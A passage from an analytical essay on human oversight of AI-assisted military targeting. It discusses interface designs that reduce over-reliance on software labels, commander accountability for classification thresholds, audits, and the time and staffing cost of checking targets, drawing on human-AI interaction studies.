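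None of these precautions is compulsory in every case. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which include slower operations, more danger to the force's own troops and targets that escape. This gives armies considerable discretion to refuse them. But software also frees time for checking. If it saves an analyst an hour of searching records, the army can't easily claim that she has no time to spend 20 minutes checking the result.

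### Changing what the operator sees

The operator could record her own judgement of the man before the software shows its label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some of its designs made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so busy officers might well try to get round them. Deciding first may also lead the operator to reject more correct labels, as earlier research on provisional decisions found.

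Hiding the software's label from a reviewer does little good if she only sees clips of people it has flagged, because she would know the label as soon as a clip appeared. To make her first judgement independent, the force would have to mix in clips of people who weren't flagged. If half the clips were of such people, she would have twice as many to review, but the force would also learn how often she considers an ordinary resident hostile.

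The interface can also display the evidence next to the label. The captain of the Vincennes might have held fire if the airliner's altitude had been on the large screen in front of him. Experiments suggest that evidence helps mainly when it makes mistakes easy to spot. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze, but not when they were hard to use. By analogy, an enlarged image of the long object could help the operator a great deal, while a list of 300 features of the man's phone use would probably just make the label look well founded.

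There is less evidence for replacing the label "hostile" with "armed". Labels describing objects didn't seem to mislead the Australian cadets, but whether the change helps still depends on what the operator's orders allow her to do to an armed man.

Software could also display "unknown" when the evidence is weak, as air-defence crews have long done. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which people examined pictures from automatic wildlife cameras that an AI had passed on to them because its predictions were uncertain. People judged the pictures more accurately if they were told that the AI had deferred to them but not what it had predicted. For the operator, "unknown" alone may thus be better than "unknown, probably hostile". Officers would also have to treat "unknown" as distinct from "hostile". If they start attacking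 unknowns when they are short of targets, the force has only lowered its threshold for attack.

### Who sets the threshold, and who checks it

The purpose of requiring a named commander to set the threshold is to satisfy the tracing condition. In the earlier example, the commander would sign a statement that the stricter threshold flags about 1,890 men, 490 of them civilians. To switch to the looser one, he would have to sign a statement that it flags another 4,410 civilians. Officers could no longer make that change informally on a day without enough targets, and the commander couldn't later claim that he hadn't been told how many civilians would be flagged. The requirement wouldn't make any label more accurate, and no experiment shows that it would reduce civilian deaths.

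The statement is only worth signing if the numbers are right, so the force needs regular audits. Auditors would take a random sample of labels and investigate each person thoroughly, using evidence not used in the score. Even if auditors found no mistakes in a sample of only 100 labels, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 30 people for every thousand labelled. They would need a new sample whenever the threshold, the area or the enemy's behaviour changed. They would also need extra cases from just above the threshold, where mistakes are most common.

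An audit can also do harm if a good result becomes a reason to stop checking individual labels, as reportedly happened with Lavender.

### Helping pilots reason

All of these measures keep the label or recommendation and try to improve how people use it. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues tested a different approach with 32 professional pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight. Their "continuous support" helped pilots follow relevant information throughout the flight, before they needed to make a decision. They compared it with a system that recommended airports.

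Pilots who get only a recommendation tend to reason backwards, starting from the proposed airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. Continuous support helped them reason forwards from the situation to a choice and think of things the system didn't cover. Combining it with recommendations also led to faster decisions, although the recommendations could interrupt the forward reasoning.

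In the case of the man on the roof, this kind of system might start informing the operator an hour earlier. It could show that he had carried two other pipes up the stairs, that the building's water had been off since Tuesday, and that no one had fired from the street. She would then know a good deal about the situation before anyone asked her whether to attack. This approach suits planned attacks and long surveillance much better than a missile alarm that leaves a minute to decide. Pilots also have an advantage over her because they are familiar with airports and share the passengers' interest in landing safely. The Kabul strike showed that more information isn't enough on its own.

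### The cost in time and missed targets

Checks take time, and some fighters will escape during them. Suppose that in the earlier example of 100,000 men, the software labels everyone above the stricter threshold "hostile" and everyone between the two thresholds "unknown", and an officer spends 20 minutes on each.

| | "Hostile" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,890 | 4,810 |
| Combatants among them | 1,400 | 400 |
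| Eight-hour shifts needed to check them all | 79 | 200 |
| Combatants found per shift, if no check fails | 18 | 2 |

A force with few analysts would sensibly leave most of the "unknown" group alone, which would keep up to 400 fighters off the list. Some of them may later kill soldiers or civilians. Anyone who recommends a threshold has to accept either those deaths, under the stricter one, or 4,410 additional civilians on the list, under the looser one.

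Finding enough staff to check the people or places that a force actually attacks may be easier than the talk of speed suggests. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said the command's system could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. At 20 minutes each, checking a thousand targets takes about 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a military that can launch a thousand strikes in a day. But the checks would require more than these staff, because a useful check may need a drone overhead or an informant on the ground, and these are scarcer than analysts.

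Delay does the most harm when the target can move or is about to attack. A Patriot crew can't spend 20 minutes on a radar track, so its protection against mistakes has to come from better classification rules, testing and training before the battle. A school next to a naval base can't move, so a force usually loses very little by postponing the strike for a day to look at a new photograph.
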